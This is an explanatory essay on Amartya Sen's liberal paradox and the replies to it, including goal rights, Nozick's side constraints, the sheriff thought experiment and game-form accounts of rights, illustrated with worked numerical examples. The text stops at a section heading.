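Suppose Anna likes white walls, Ben likes yellow ones, and each cares more about the other's walls than about their own. Both prefer yw (yellow for Anna, white for Ben) to wy, where each has the colour they like. We can get from wy to yw by repainting one bedroom at a time.

| Change | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's walls go from yellow to white | better | worse |
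| Anna's walls then go from white to yellow | worse | better |

Ben and Anna each dislike the change to their own bedroom walls, but accept it because they gain more from the change to the other's. So they agree about the two changes together but disagree about each one separately, and in both cases the bedroom's owner is the one who loses.

Suppose instead that Anna likes yellow walls, Ben likes white ones, and neither cares about the colour of the other's room. Both still prefer yw to wy, but now because each gets the colour they want in their own room. The Pareto principle treats the two cases alike because it depends only on the fact that both people prefer yw. Sen thinks their motives matter too. In his view, a shared preference has a strong claim on society when it comes from people's wishes about their own bedrooms, but a much weaker one when it comes from their wishes about somebody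 else's.

In this example we can work out the motives from the rest of Anna's and Ben's rankings. Sen also thought that even complete information about everyone's utility would sometimes leave out something that matters.

### Redistribution and torture

His example, from *Personal Utilities and Public Judgements* (1979), compares three states of a society with two members. In state $x$, person 1 is poor and person 2 is rich. In state $y$, an egalitarian government has moved some of person 2's wealth to person 1. In state $z$, the government has left the wealth alone and lets person 1, who is a sadist, torture person 2. Each person has the same utility in $y$ as in $z$, and total utility in both is higher than in $x$. Some invented figures make this concrete:

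| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$: no change | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| $y$: redistribution | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| $z$: torture | 6 | 9 | 15 |

*Welfarism* is the view that we should judge social states only by the utility each person has in them. A welfarist's evaluation $W$ therefore has the form

$$W(s) = F(u_1(s), u_2(s))$$

where $u_i(s)$ is person $i$'s utility in state $s$. Since $u_1(y) = u_1(z)$ and $u_2(y) = u_2(z)$, it follows that $W(y) = W(z)$. The choice of $F$ makes no difference. A utilitarian who adds utilities up, and an egalitarian who gives extra weight to the worse off, must both hold that the torture is exactly as good as the tax. Anyone who thinks that the tax is better has to use some other information, such as the fact that person 1's gain in $z$ comes from hurting someone.

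The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism against examples like this. He said we are very unlikely to meet a case where letting a sadist have his way maximises utility, and that we formed our ordinary moral principles for practical use, not for fantastic cases. He granted that if Nazis wanted to have no Jews around, intensely enough to outweigh all the suffering this caused, a utilitarian would have to satisfy them, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazis had such intense desires. Chang replies that the desires need not be fantastically strong, because we can imagine more Nazis and fewer Jews. If each victim loses 1,000 units of utility by being expelled and each Nazi gains one, then 1,001 Nazis per victim are enough for the gains to exceed the losses. Hare may be right that satisfying the sadist or the Nazis usually wouldn't maximise utility. But a welfarist then objects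 to the torture only because the sadist doesn't enjoy it enough, and people don't usually object to torture for that reason.

This argument doesn't yet conflict with the Pareto principle, however, because both people are indifferent between $y$ and $z$, so the principle doesn't rank one state above the other. Sen calls the principle a "weak form of welfarism", because it makes other information unnecessary only when everyone's utility rankings coincide. To get a conflict, we have to change the example. Let $z'$ be the torture state with a small gift to both people from outside, so that their utilities are 6.1 and 9.1. Both people now prefer $z'$ to $y$, so the Pareto principle ranks $z'$ above $y$. Anyone who thinks the difference between a tax and torture matters more than a small gift will want to rank $y$ above $z'$ and give up the principle.

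The changed example is harder for Sen to answer than the original. In $z'$, person 2 would himself rather keep his money and suffer the torture than pay the tax. Sen can easily say that society should give little weight to the sadist's pleasure, but it is harder to explain on whose behalf society should insist on the tax when the victim would turn it down.

### What a preference may be

Part of the disagreement arises because "preference" has more than one meaning. When we say that Prude prefers reading the novel himself to letting Lewd read it, we could mean that he would choose this if it were up to him, that it would be better for him, or that he judges it the better state of affairs. Sen's theorem holds for any of these meanings, as long as we use the same one throughout, but the case for the Pareto principle depends on which one we use.

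If preferences are *choices*, the case for the principle is that society should respect what people choose. But Prude's preference between "Prude reads" and "Lewd reads" is partly about what Lewd does. Prude would choose between them only in the sense that any of us might choose how other people spend their evenings if we had the power. Someone who values choice because people should run their own lives has little reason to give this preference any weight, and good reason to protect Lewd's choice of reading. People also choose things for reasons unrelated to their own good, as when a guest takes the smallest slice of cake out of politeness. So even if everyone would choose $x$ over $y$, it doesn't follow that anyone is better off in $x$.

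If preferences track *benefit*, the case for the Pareto principle is much stronger, since a society that violates it makes all its members worse off. But then both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it only if both would benefit. Lewd would, because he would enjoy Prude's discomfort more than the book. It is less clear that Prude would. He thinks the book indecent, but if Lewd reads it quietly at home, Prude may disapprove without suffering in any way. In that case, Prude reading the book is better for Lewd but worse for Prude, who has to sit through a novel he can't stand. The Pareto principle then doesn't apply, because the two men's interests conflict.

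If preferences are *judgments* about which state is better, the principle requires society to accept its members' shared opinion. This is probably closest to what Sen had in mind when he said that there was something central in unanimity, since a government that rejects the considered view of all its citizens needs some authority other than theirs. But people can reach the same verdict for reasons that they reject in each other. Prude may think it better that he read the book because it would corrupt Lewd, and Lewd may agree because he thinks Prude needs corrupting. A person may also judge a state to be worse and still not want society to prevent it, as Prude might if Lewd read the book. Sen built a rule on this idea, which counts only the part of a person's ranking that the person wants to count.

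The Pareto principle in Sen's theorem covers all unanimous preferences, including those that come from disapproval, politeness or spite. The usual defence of the principle is that nobody should have to be worse off for the sake of an abstract rule. This is a defence of unanimous benefit, which is easily confused with unanimous preference. Sen can accept much of this defence and still deny that it supports a principle this broad.

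### Rights as part of the outcome

If utility isn't the only thing that matters, an evaluation of outcomes can also include rights. Sen's *Rights and Agency* (1982) does this with *goal rights*, which are rights whose fulfilment counts as part of the value of an outcome and whose violation counts against it.

Welfarists can care about rights too, but only as a means to utility. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) gives the example of assessing a law on internet security. A welfarist would count a loss of privacy only so far as it changed people's utility. If people never found out that someone was reading their letters, and it had no other effects, the welfarist would see no loss. If privacy is a goal right, however, reading the letters is bad in itself.

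One simple way to write this down is

$$V(s) = \sum_i u_i(s) - \sum_k w_k v_k(s)$$

where $v_k(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ contains a violation of right $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the weight of that right. Nothing in the idea of a goal right requires us to add up utilities or to use fixed weights, but the formula is easy to work with.

Suppose you learn that ten men are going to beat up a stranger tonight. You can warn him in time only by taking your neighbour's car, which she has refused to lend you. Each attacker would gain 5 units of utility from the beating, and the victim would lose 40. Your neighbour would lose 3 units from annoyance if you took the car. Let the right not to be beaten have a weight of 100, and the neighbour's right to her car a weight of 5.

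| | Utility | Rights | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $50 - 40 = 10$ | $-100$ | $-90$ |
| Take the car | $-3$ | $-5$ | $-8$ |

The sum of utilities is higher if you do nothing, because there are so many attackers. If the sum also includes rights, you should take the car, since one small violation prevents a grave one. Robert Nozick instead treated rights as side constraints, which are limits on what others may do. If your neighbour's right is such a limit, you can't weigh it against the beating. *Capabilities and Human Rights* (Nussbaum, 1997) also contrasts Nozick's side constraints with Sen's view of rights as goals.

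The same formula applies to the novel. We assign each man 2 units for his favourite outcome, 1 for his second and 0 for his last. We assume that Prude would read the book only if somebody made him, that Lewd would go without it only if somebody stopped him, and that both rights have the same weight $w$.

| | Utility | Rights | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 2 | $-w$ | $2 - w$ |
| Prude reads | 3 | $-w$ | $3 - w$ |
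| Lewd reads | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If $w$ is greater than 2, "Lewd reads" is the best outcome, even though both men prefer "Prude reads". If $w$ is less than 2, "Prude reads" is best. So rights override the men's shared preference only if they are given enough weight, which fits Sen's view that the Pareto principle must sometimes, but not always, give way.

Minimal liberalism fails here as well. Whatever the value of $w$, "Prude reads" ranks above "nobody reads", although Prude is supposed to be decisive over that pair. Each of the two states contains one rights violation, so utility alone determines their ranking. A goal right is therefore weaker than a right in Sen's theorem, because other considerations can always outweigh it. Someone who adopts goal rights gives up more than one of the theorem's premises.

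### Does liberty show up in outcomes?

Goal rights make sense only if we can tell from a description of an outcome whether people had their rights. Some critics deny that we can. In an early reply to two of them, Hillinger and Lapham, Sen remarked that they did not question the validity of his theorem, only whether his condition was the correct notion of liberalism. Later critics argued that liberty depends on who controls a decision, not on what the decision produces.

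Sen answered in *Liberty and Social Choice* (1983) with the case of an unconscious patient who would have refused a certain treatment. The doctors respect this and withhold the treatment, although they think that doing so reduces the chances of recovery. They have served the patient's liberty even though the patient controls nothing. Sen therefore compares what happens with what the person would have chosen, whoever makes the choice, and says that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

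Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, agrees with Sen but adds a requirement. The patient must get what she would have chosen because she would have chosen it, and the doctors would have to treat her if she had wanted that instead. If they withhold the drug only because the hospital has run out, they haven't respected her wishes. A description of an outcome must therefore also include how it came about, or we couldn't tell respect from luck. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, rejects Sen's defence altogether and argues that the theorem rests on a misleading characterisation of liberty. The patient is a good example for Sen because she can't choose for herself. Prude and Lewd can choose for themselves, so their case gives us much less reason to consider anything beyond who decides.

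### Evaluating from a position

Goal rights have a consequence that many people find hard to accept. If a beating counts as a loss of 100 no matter who commits it, you should beat up one innocent person whenever that would prevent two similar beatings, since losing 100 is better than losing 200. But most of us think we have a special responsibility for what we do ourselves.

*Rights and Agency* offers a way to include this responsibility in the evaluation of outcomes, by letting the evaluation depend on who makes it. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, defines such a morality as one that gives different agents different functions to maximise. Suppose you must give your own violations triple weight. Beating one person to save two now counts as 300 against 200, so you should refuse. Taking the car counts for 15 for the violation plus 3 for the annoyance, far less than 90, so you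 should still take it. A bystander, who is responsible for none of this, can still think one beating is better than two.

Sen supported the idea with an analogy. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and both judgments can be objective, because anyone standing in the same place would see the same thing. Similarly, a violation may be worse from the position of the person who commits it. Regan points out that Sen discusses this kind of theory with apparent favour but doesn't recommend it.

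Regan accepts that the idea is free of contradiction and need not be arbitrary. If Jones should help his son Tommy and Smith should help his son John, both are following the rule that parents should help their own children. But he doesn't think the analogy works. Everest looks different from the south because a different pattern of light reaches the eye. If Tommy breaks his leg, Jones and Smith have the same broken leg in view, and nothing corresponds to the different patterns of light. Regan also considers a case where Smith does what is best from Smith's position but worse from Jones's. If Jones simply judges outcomes from his own position, he has to say that Smith acted rightly but produced worse consequences. The value Jones assigns to those consequences then can't explain why Smith was right.

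That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive right action from good outcomes, but less so for someone who only wants to say that our own violations count for more. But if the multiplier only reflects what a person may not do, it is very similar to a limit on action, and less remains of the idea that rights are goals.

### If nobody wants it, whom does it help?

The main objection to Sen is that when society violates the Pareto principle, every member would have preferred something else. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who respond to the same conflict by rejecting rights as basic principles, stress that this includes whoever the right was meant to protect. J. J. C. Smart had earlier called keeping to a rule in such cases "rule worship". Sen therefore has to explain why society should respect a right when both Prude and Lewd would be happier if it didn't.

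The distinction between kinds of preference gives Sen part of a reply. If Prude only disapproves of Lewd's reading, he is no worse off when Lewd reads, and the right does help someone, because it spares Prude a book he dislikes. To make the Pareto principle universal, we would have to treat such disapproval as an injury. Sen warned that "individual liberty may have to be revoked" then, whenever enough people have strong views about how others live.

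But if we stipulate that both men really would be happier, the reply has to rest on the source of their happiness. Lewd's gain comes from Prude's discomfort and Prude's from Lewd's deprivation, and Sen can say, as he says of the sadist, that such gains count for little. This is convincing if Prude objects to reading the book, but much less so if he would gladly take it himself when told that Lewd will otherwise have it. He would then be getting protection he doesn't want, like the victim who prefers torture to a tax. Chang concludes that liberal rights alone don't justify rejecting the Pareto principle, because a familiar liberal view lets people give up their rights when they would rather have something else.

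## Nozick's answer: rights limit actions and do not rank outcomes

In Sen's theorem, Lewd's right to read a book is a rule about how society must rank two social states. Nozick (1974) argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that treating rights this way creates the problem. Suppose you have a right to live in New York or in Massachusetts, and you choose Massachusetts. Your choice rules out every social state in which you live in New York, so society has no reason to consider those states, but it doesn't move any state up or down a social ranking.

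### Choosing first, ranking afterwards

Nozick's scheme has two steps. People first exercise their rights as they please, and each exercise fixes some feature of the world. Society then chooses among whatever is left. If $A_i$ is the set of social states that person $i$'s own choices leave open, society picks the highest-ranked state in

$$A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

Whatever people choose, there must be at least one state that nobody has ruled out, so their rights must be what Nozick calls *co-possible*. Society may even rank all the states in advance, as long as it then chooses the highest-ranked state that remains.

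Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the novel, and society has to decide whether to put a lamp in their street. There are eight social states. Prude leaves his copy shut, which rules out four of them, and Lewd reads his, which rules out two more. The remaining two differ only in the lamp, and society can rank them however it likes. Both men would rather Prude were the only reader, but their choices have already ruled out the states in which he is.

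With a single copy, we have to know whose it is. Say it belongs to Lewd, who can read it or hand it to Prude. If Lewd hands it over, Prude will leave it shut, because "nobody reads" is his favourite outcome. It is also Lewd's least favourite, so Lewd keeps the book and reads it. (A binding promise from Prude to read it would change this, but that is a different answer to the paradox.)

The scheme also removes the contradiction from Gibbard's case, in which Anna wants her walls to match Ben's and Ben wants his to differ. Each paints their own walls, and the result is one of the four states. One of them will be disappointed, but the right to paint your own walls does not guarantee that you will like the result.

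Nozick rejects the theorem's premise of minimal liberalism, because he denies that a right makes anyone decisive over a social ranking. He can keep the other premises. Suppose society ranks "Prude reads" first, "Lewd reads" second and "nobody reads" third. This ranking respects the one preference the two men share, and it has a best state. Prude is not decisive, since society ranks "Prude reads" above "nobody reads" against his wishes, but he still doesn't have to read the book.

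### An outcome that both would exchange for another

Nozick's answer removes the inconsistency in the ranking, but it does not guarantee a Pareto-efficient outcome. Lewd reads the book, although both men would prefer that Prude read it. If we state the Pareto principle for society's final choice from all the states, as Geist does, it rules out "Lewd reads", and Nozick has to reject the principle too.

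Nozick argues that if society chose the best state from a ranking and then let people exercise their rights within it, something would have to stop their choices from turning it into a different state. Suppose society picks "Prude reads" and gives Prude the book. He shuts it, so nobody is reading, and then Lewd picks it up. To keep "Prude reads" in place, society would have to watch Prude and make him keep reading. Nozick thought that any principle requiring a particular pattern of outcomes would need such continuous interference.

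In a note, Nozick asks whether Pareto efficiency is itself such a pattern, and observes that an efficient distribution can stop being efficient when new opportunities arise. In the example of the novel, Lewd can move society from an efficient state to an inefficient one without any new opportunity, just by reading the book. "Nobody reads" is efficient, because any change would be worse for Prude, but "Lewd reads" is not.

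Mezzetti (1987), in *Paretian Efficiency, Rawlsian Justice and the Nozick Theory of Rights*, agrees that inefficient outcomes are "perfectly possible" under Nozick's scheme. In Mezzetti's formal version, outcomes are efficient if nobody cares about the private features of other people's lives and society avoids public arrangements that everyone likes less than an available alternative. The first condition excludes Prude and Lewd, because each cares about what the other reads. Mezzetti also doubts that anyone assessing institutions can ignore their outcomes altogether. Nozick's defence has to be that nobody is entitled to impose the better outcome, however many people would welcome it.

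### Side constraints

Under Nozick's *side constraints*, you may promote any goal, including the general welfare, but only by acts that violate nobody's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that these rights precede any social contract and bind governments as well as individuals.

Nozick's reason comes from Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. A tool is a mere means, so we may use it in any way that serves our purposes, as long as we respect what we owe to other people. Nozick thinks political philosophy is concerned only with certain ways of using people, mainly physical aggression.

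We accept some pain for a greater benefit when we go to the dentist now to avoid a worse toothache later. Nozick argues that a defender of the general welfare can't use this to justify harming some people so that others gain more, because the person who suffers at the dentist's is the person who later benefits. Society is not a larger person who feels both the harm and the gain. If we sacrifice one individual for the rest, he loses the only life he has, and the benefits go to somebody else.

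This argument doesn't fit the liberal paradox very well. If society makes Prude read the book, it isn't clearly sacrificing him to Lewd, because Prude would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Nozick grants that his argument against sacrificing one person for another doesn't rule out using force on people for their own benefit. To rule that out, he says, one must emphasise that each individual has his own life to lead. He can also reply that preferring an outcome is different from consenting to what others do to bring it about, but that reply protects Prude by requiring his consent rather than by appealing to the separateness of persons.

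### One killing to prevent five

Side constraints differ most from other views of rights when violating a right once would prevent several violations of the same right. Lecture notes from Pomona College include the example of a sheriff who could save innocent lives by killing an innocent man. Suppose a mob will kill five innocent people tonight unless the sheriff hangs an innocent stranger, and each death reduces total utility by 100 units.

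- *An outcome ranking that counts only utility.* Hanging the stranger costs 100 and refusing costs 500, so the sheriff should hang him.
- *A goal right*, whose violation makes the outcome worse in itself. If each killing counts for a further 100 as a violation, hanging costs 200 and refusing costs 1,000. He should still hang the stranger.
- *A side constraint.* The sheriff may not hang him, whatever the totals are. He may warn the five, send for help or stand in the mob's way.

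To separate the first two views, suppose the crowd is peaceful but each of its 150 members would get one unit of pleasure from a hanging. Counting only utility, the hanging has a net value of 50. Including the goal right lowers this to −50, so the sheriff should refuse.

| | Hang one to stop five killings | Hang one to please a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Utility alone | required | required |
| Goal right | required | forbidden |
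| Side constraint | forbidden | forbidden |

Nozick calls the second view, when minimising violations is the goal, a "utilitarianism of rights".

Giving the sheriff's own violations extra weight, as in the position-relative theory that Sen discussed, does not quite turn the side constraint into a goal. Triple weight isn't enough, since the loss from hanging would still be only 400. With any finite weight, he should hang the stranger if doing so would save enough victims. Nozick considers an infinite weight and dismisses it as a gimmick, and even that would not quite work. If the sheriff knew that he would murder two people next week unless he murdered one today, all three violations would be his own, so the extra weight would give him no reason to prefer the two murders to the one. A side constraint would still forbid today's murder.

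### Can it be wrong to minimise wrongs?

Nozick himself raises the objection that if violating a right is so bad, we should do whatever leads to the fewest violations. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, reports the intuition that it is wrong to violate one person even to stop two others from committing similar violations. It is difficult to explain why this would be wrong.

Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, traces the puzzle to the ordinary idea that if you have a goal, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational to take the better option, other things being equal. Anyone who thinks killing the innocent is wrong presumably also thinks it preferable that no such killings occur. Yet the constraint requires the sheriff to allow five killings rather than bring about one.

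The philosopher Philippa Foot tried to dissolve the puzzle by questioning the phrase "better state of affairs". She thought it makes sense when we are deciding whom to rescue, but has no clear ordinary sense when one of the options is unjust. Scheffler replies that we understand well what people mean when they say that breaking a promise or violating a right would have better results. We also don't need the phrase to state the puzzle, because we can count killings and see that one is fewer than five.

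A second reply is that morality gives each of us the goal of not killing anyone, but no goal about the total number of killings. Egoists think this way about their own advantage, and nobody finds it paradoxical that they ignore everyone else's. But Scheffler points out that morality is supposed to restrain people even when a killing would serve their interests. If killings don't matter from any point of view beyond the sheriff's own, it's hard to see why he should refrain when killing would suit him.

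Brandon Hogan emphasises that the mob's members still decide for themselves whether to kill, even if hanging the stranger may influence them. This helps to explain why we would blame them and not the sheriff for the five deaths. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because we often act on predictions about other people's free choices, as when we lock our doors, and the sheriff may be almost certain what the mob will do.

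Frances Kamm defends constraints on the ground that they imply a higher moral status for everyone. The review of *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her case of Joe, Jim and Susan, in which violating Joe's rights would protect Jim and Susan from similar violations. If morality permits this, all three have a lower status, since it would equally permit violating Jim's or Susan's rights to protect the others. A constraint makes each of them *inviolable*, even though more of them may suffer violations. *The Coptown Case* (2015) denies that inviolability gives people any more dignity than having their welfare counted. The five people facing the mob might reasonably object that a rule which leaves them to die does little for their dignity.

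Nozick's appeal to separate persons has a similar weakness. The stranger gets nothing in return for his death, but neither do the five, and each of them has only one life too. To justify the sheriff's refusal, Nozick must also claim that using a person is worse than failing to prevent others from harming people. Many of us believe this, but it doesn't follow from our being separate. Scheffler leaves open that constraints could be defended, either by finding some further reason for them or by showing that there is more to rationality than maximising.

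Someone who finds this objection decisive can still accept part of Nozick's answer to Sen. In the story of the novel, violating a right would not prevent any other violation. One could therefore agree that Prude's refusal settles whether he reads the book, and still think the sheriff should hang the stranger.

### Very high stakes

Suppose the mob will kill ten thousand people instead of five. Nozick asks in a note whether we may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. Bruns (2021) distinguishes absolute from moderate views of constraints. On an absolute view, the sheriff must still refuse. A moderate might forbid killing one innocent person unless doing so prevents more than some number $T$ of killings.

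This still differs from a goal right. If $T$ is 1,000, the sheriff may not kill one person to save five or five hundred, whereas under a goal right he may kill one to save two. But no particular $T$ seems right, and it would be strange if one more victim made a forbidden killing permissible.

A threshold above which constraints give way would make them easier to accept in a catastrophe, but it would weaken Nozick's explanation of them. He imagines borrowing a tool on the condition that you don't use it in a certain way unless the gain is large enough, and he says that it remains a tool even with respect to that use. By the same reasoning, a person whom we may kill when the gain is large enough remains a means to our ends. A moderate who accepts a threshold can still give Nozick's answer to Sen, because nothing in the dispute between Prude and Lewd comes near a catastrophe.

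### Do consequences decide which constraints exist?

We can apply a side constraint without calculating what would happen if we broke it. It is less clear that we can decide which constraints there are without looking at consequences. Nozick says that owning a knife lets you leave it anywhere you like except in somebody's chest. That exception is easy to justify, but his account of how people first come to own things depends on how their ownership affects others.

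Nozick takes from John Locke the idea that a person may acquire something unowned only if this doesn't make others worse off. If you take a grain of sand from Coney Island, nobody else may use that grain, but there is plenty of sand left. Fencing off a village's only well would fail the condition, because the other villagers would lose their water supply. To judge whether a whole system of private property leaves non-owners worse off, Nozick considers effects such as higher production and more freedom to experiment. So consequences help to determine who has a property right, even if the owner need not consider them afterwards.

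This needn't be inconsistent. A referee can enforce a rule without asking whether it improves this match, even though the people who wrote the rule thought about what would make for good matches. But Sen can object that if the effects on other people can decide whether a right exists, Nozick needs to explain why they can never count against it later.

Nozick also cannot avoid the earlier question by leaving everything to individual choice. A right for Anna to play the piano at night and a right for Ben to sleep in quiet are not co-possible, so at most one of them can be on the list before people start choosing. Neither Anna nor Ben is obviously using the other as a tool, and it is hard to see how anyone could decide between the two rights without asking how loud the piano is and how badly Ben sleeps.

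## Rights as game forms

Nozick described his alternative to Sen without formal definitions, and later writers made it precise with a concept from game theory, the *game form*. Their version lets us check whether Sen's condition conflicts with ordinary rights, and whether Prude and Lewd reach a better outcome once rights no longer determine a social ranking.

### Actions, outcomes and permissions

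A game form lists the people involved, the strategies open to each of them, and the outcome that each combination of strategies produces. If $s_i$ is person $i$'s strategy, the outcome is the social state

$$x = g(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n)$$

A game form leaves out people's preferences. The rules of an auction, for example, stay the same whoever bids. Once we add preferences, we have a *game* and can ask how people will play it.

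Suppose two people each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each must wear one of them.

| | Person 2 wears white | Person 2 wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 wears white | ww | wb |
| Person 1 wears blue | bw | bb |

Person 1 picks a row and person 2 picks a column. Each cell is a complete social state of the kind Sen's condition is about, but neither person can pick a cell alone.

People may be able to do things they have no right to do. Person 2, for example, could hide person 1's blue shirt. Pattanaik and Xu therefore divide the actions available to a person at each point into permissible and impermissible ones. A permissible strategy is a plan with no impermissible actions. A right then means that certain actions are permissible for its holder and certain actions are impermissible for everyone else. If you have a right to practise the religion of your choice, you may be a Hindu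 or a Muslim, and your employer may not punish you for it.

Some rights consist almost entirely of other people's duties. Your right against arrest without a warrant gives you nothing in particular to do and only limits the police. A creditor's right to repayment on demand requires the debtor to hand over the money, not just to leave the creditor alone.

"Permissible" here means only that an action is within the rules. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, stress that the rules need not be morally justified, and that the approach simply assumes people follow them. (Who should write the rules is a separate question, which leads to the problem of where the personal sphere ends.)

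### What a person can guarantee

In 1981 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors defined rights by what people can guarantee. Under his definition, a group has a right to a set of states $B$ if the law entitles the group to a final state in $B$ (Peleg and Peters 2010, *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms*). Person 1 has a right to the set {ww, wb} because he can wear white, and to {bw, bb} because he can wear blue. He has no right to ww by itself because it also depends on what person 2 wears.

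Game theorists call a full list of such powers an *effectivity function*. A group $S$ is *effective* for $B$ if its members have strategies that keep the outcome in $B$ whatever everyone else does:

$$\text{for some } s_S, \quad g(s_S, s_{-S}) \in B \ \text{ for all } s_{-S}$$

The list has to include groups because some rights take more than one person to exercise. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, borrows a case from Gibbard in which Angelina may stay single, marry Edwin or marry a judge. Angelina alone can guarantee that she stays single. Edwin alone can guarantee only that she doesn't marry him, so she could still stay single or marry the judge. They have to act together to guarantee that they marry each other.

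Sugden had proposed a similar view in 1978, and in 1985 he used the idea of effectivity more informally to discuss whether particular game forms respect particular rights. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights Revisited*, then formulated rights as game forms and compared this formulation directly with Sen's. They argued, mainly from a counterexample about shirts, that Sen's concept often conflicts with our intuitive view of rights.

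### Two white shirts

Let the two people have these preferences:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | ww | bb | wb | bw |
| Person 2 | wb | bw | ww | bb |

Person 1 wants the shirts to match and person 2 wants them to differ, just as Anna and Ben disagreed about their walls. They dress at the same time, and neither knows anything about the other's preferences. Both are cautious, so each picks the shirt whose worst possible outcome is less bad.

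- If person 1 wears white, the outcome is ww or wb, and the worse of these is his third choice. If he wears blue, the outcome is bb or bw, and the worse is his fourth choice. He wears white.
- If person 2 wears white, the outcome is ww or bw, and the worse is his third choice. If he wears blue, the outcome is wb or bb, and the worse is his fourth choice. He wears white too.

The outcome is ww, but person 2 prefers wb, which differs only in the colour of his own shirt. If he is decisive over these two states, society may not choose ww when wb is available. Sen's condition therefore implies that society has failed to respect person 2's right, even though he chose the shirt he wanted to wear and nobody interfered.

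Giving person 2 the other relevant pair, bw and bb, doesn't help. Suppose person 1 ranks the states bw, wb, bb, ww and person 2 ranks them bb, ww, bw, wb. If both are cautious again, the outcome is bw, although person 2 prefers bb.

In this example, person 2's decisiveness over a single pair is consistent by itself, but it conflicts with what happens when two people dress as they please. This conflict doesn't depend on the Pareto principle or on a clash between two people's rights.

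If person 2 had known that person 1 would wear white, he would have worn blue. Letting him see person 1's shirt before he chooses would therefore produce wb, as his decisiveness requires, but Peleg points out that it would also give him an extra power. He could guarantee that the shirts match by copying person 1, or that they differ by doing the opposite, and he can do neither if they dress at the same time. A right to choose your own shirt doesn't normally include the power to settle whether it matches somebody else's. Person 1 could also now complain, because he would be wearing white beside a blue shirt when he would rather wear blue.

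### Two states or many

Pattanaik and Xu explain the counterexample by distinguishing two kinds of decisiveness. Person 2 is *locally decisive* over ww and wb if society must follow his preference when those are the only two states available. He is *globally decisive* if society must reject the one he likes less whenever both are available, even if other states are too. Sen's condition requires global decisiveness.

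Local decisiveness fits our ordinary idea of the right. Suppose person 1's blue shirt is in the wash, and person 2 knows this. Only ww and wb are possible, so person 2 wears blue because he prefers wb. Free choice now produces exactly what local decisiveness requires. (If he doesn't know about the wash, he may cautiously wear white again, so even local decisiveness can fail.)

To get from local to global decisiveness we need another assumption:

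$$C(\{x,y\}) = \{x\} \;\Rightarrow\; y \notin C(S) \ \text{ whenever } x, y \in S$$

That is, if society would choose $x$ over $y$ when nothing else is available, it must also reject $y$ when there are further options. This is a reasonable requirement for a single chooser, including a planner. If you would pick tea over coffee, it would be odd to pick coffee because there is also juice. But ww resulted from two people's separate decisions, not from a planner's choice among the four states, and there is no reason to expect the results of separate decisions to be as consistent as one person's choices.

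Pattanaik and Xu argue that the problem goes further. Suppose both people become optimists, and each picks the shirt that could lead to the best outcome. Person 1 wears white hoping for ww, person 2 wears blue hoping for wb, and the outcome is wb. The outcome has changed even though the preferences and the available states have not. Intuitively, both the old and new outcomes respect everyone's rights. A rule that maps each preference profile to a social choice cannot easily represent this, because the outcome also depends on how people deal with uncertainty.

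However, local decisiveness is too weak to define a right. Under Geist's rule that escapes the paradox by choosing pair by pair, Prude is locally decisive but still has to read the book. A game form protects him by not allowing anyone to make him read.

Sen's condition also seems more natural in the novel example than in the shirt example. Pattanaik and Xu observe that with one copy and two possible readers, the two men cannot each decide for themselves, so somebody has to allocate the book. That planner can reasonably consider what each man wants and try to be consistent.

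### Sen's reply

Sen replied to Gaertner and colleagues in *Minimal Liberty* (1992). They had raised, as an important question, how society decides which strategies are admissible for each person. Sen thought that the relation between their approach and his depended on the answer. "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'", he wrote (quoted in Suzumura and Yoshihara, *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, 2008). He argued that we should look instead at what a game form contains and why, and he found a clear correspondence with social choice there.

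An example from Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrates his point. A smoker and a non-smoker share a train compartment, and the railway company has to choose the rules. It could let the smoker smoke whenever he likes and the non-smoker stay or leave, or it could let the smoker smoke only with the non-smoker's permission. Suppose the smoker would most like to smoke alone, then to smoke in company, and last to go without. The non-smoker would most like to sit in clean air, then to leave, and last to sit in the smoke.

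| Rules | What happens |
|---|---|
| Free smoking | The smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves |
| Smoking by permission | Nobody smokes and both stay |

Both sets of rules are game forms, but so is a rule that lets one passenger decide everything. Suzumura and Yoshihara accept that the concept of a game form by itself has very little to do with liberalism. To choose between the rules, the company has to consider facts about outcomes, namely who will breathe smoke and who will stand in the corridor.

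Sen also insisted that some rights concern results and not only choices. If the non-smoker has a right to clean air, that right is not fulfilled when her compartment fills with smoke, even if she could choose freely among several seats.

A defender of game forms can accommodate many such rights by looking at what people can guarantee. McQuillin and Sugden suggest representing a right to freedom from hunger as each person's power to ensure that he isn't hungry. But this doesn't work for Sen's unconscious patient, who has no strategies. We could still say that her doctors have a duty to withhold the treatment she would have refused. However, to explain why they have this duty rather than the opposite one, we have to mention her preferences, which a game form leaves out.

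Sen is right that we can't tell which game forms are liberal without looking at their outcomes, but the shirt example still counts against his condition. Outcomes may help show why people should choose their own clothes, yet it doesn't follow that person 2 must end up in wb whenever he prefers it to ww. The two sides continued to disagree after this exchange. Pattanaik (1996), in *On Modelling Individual Rights*, found ambiguities "even about what would seem to be purely logical points".

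### Why did the employer fire her?

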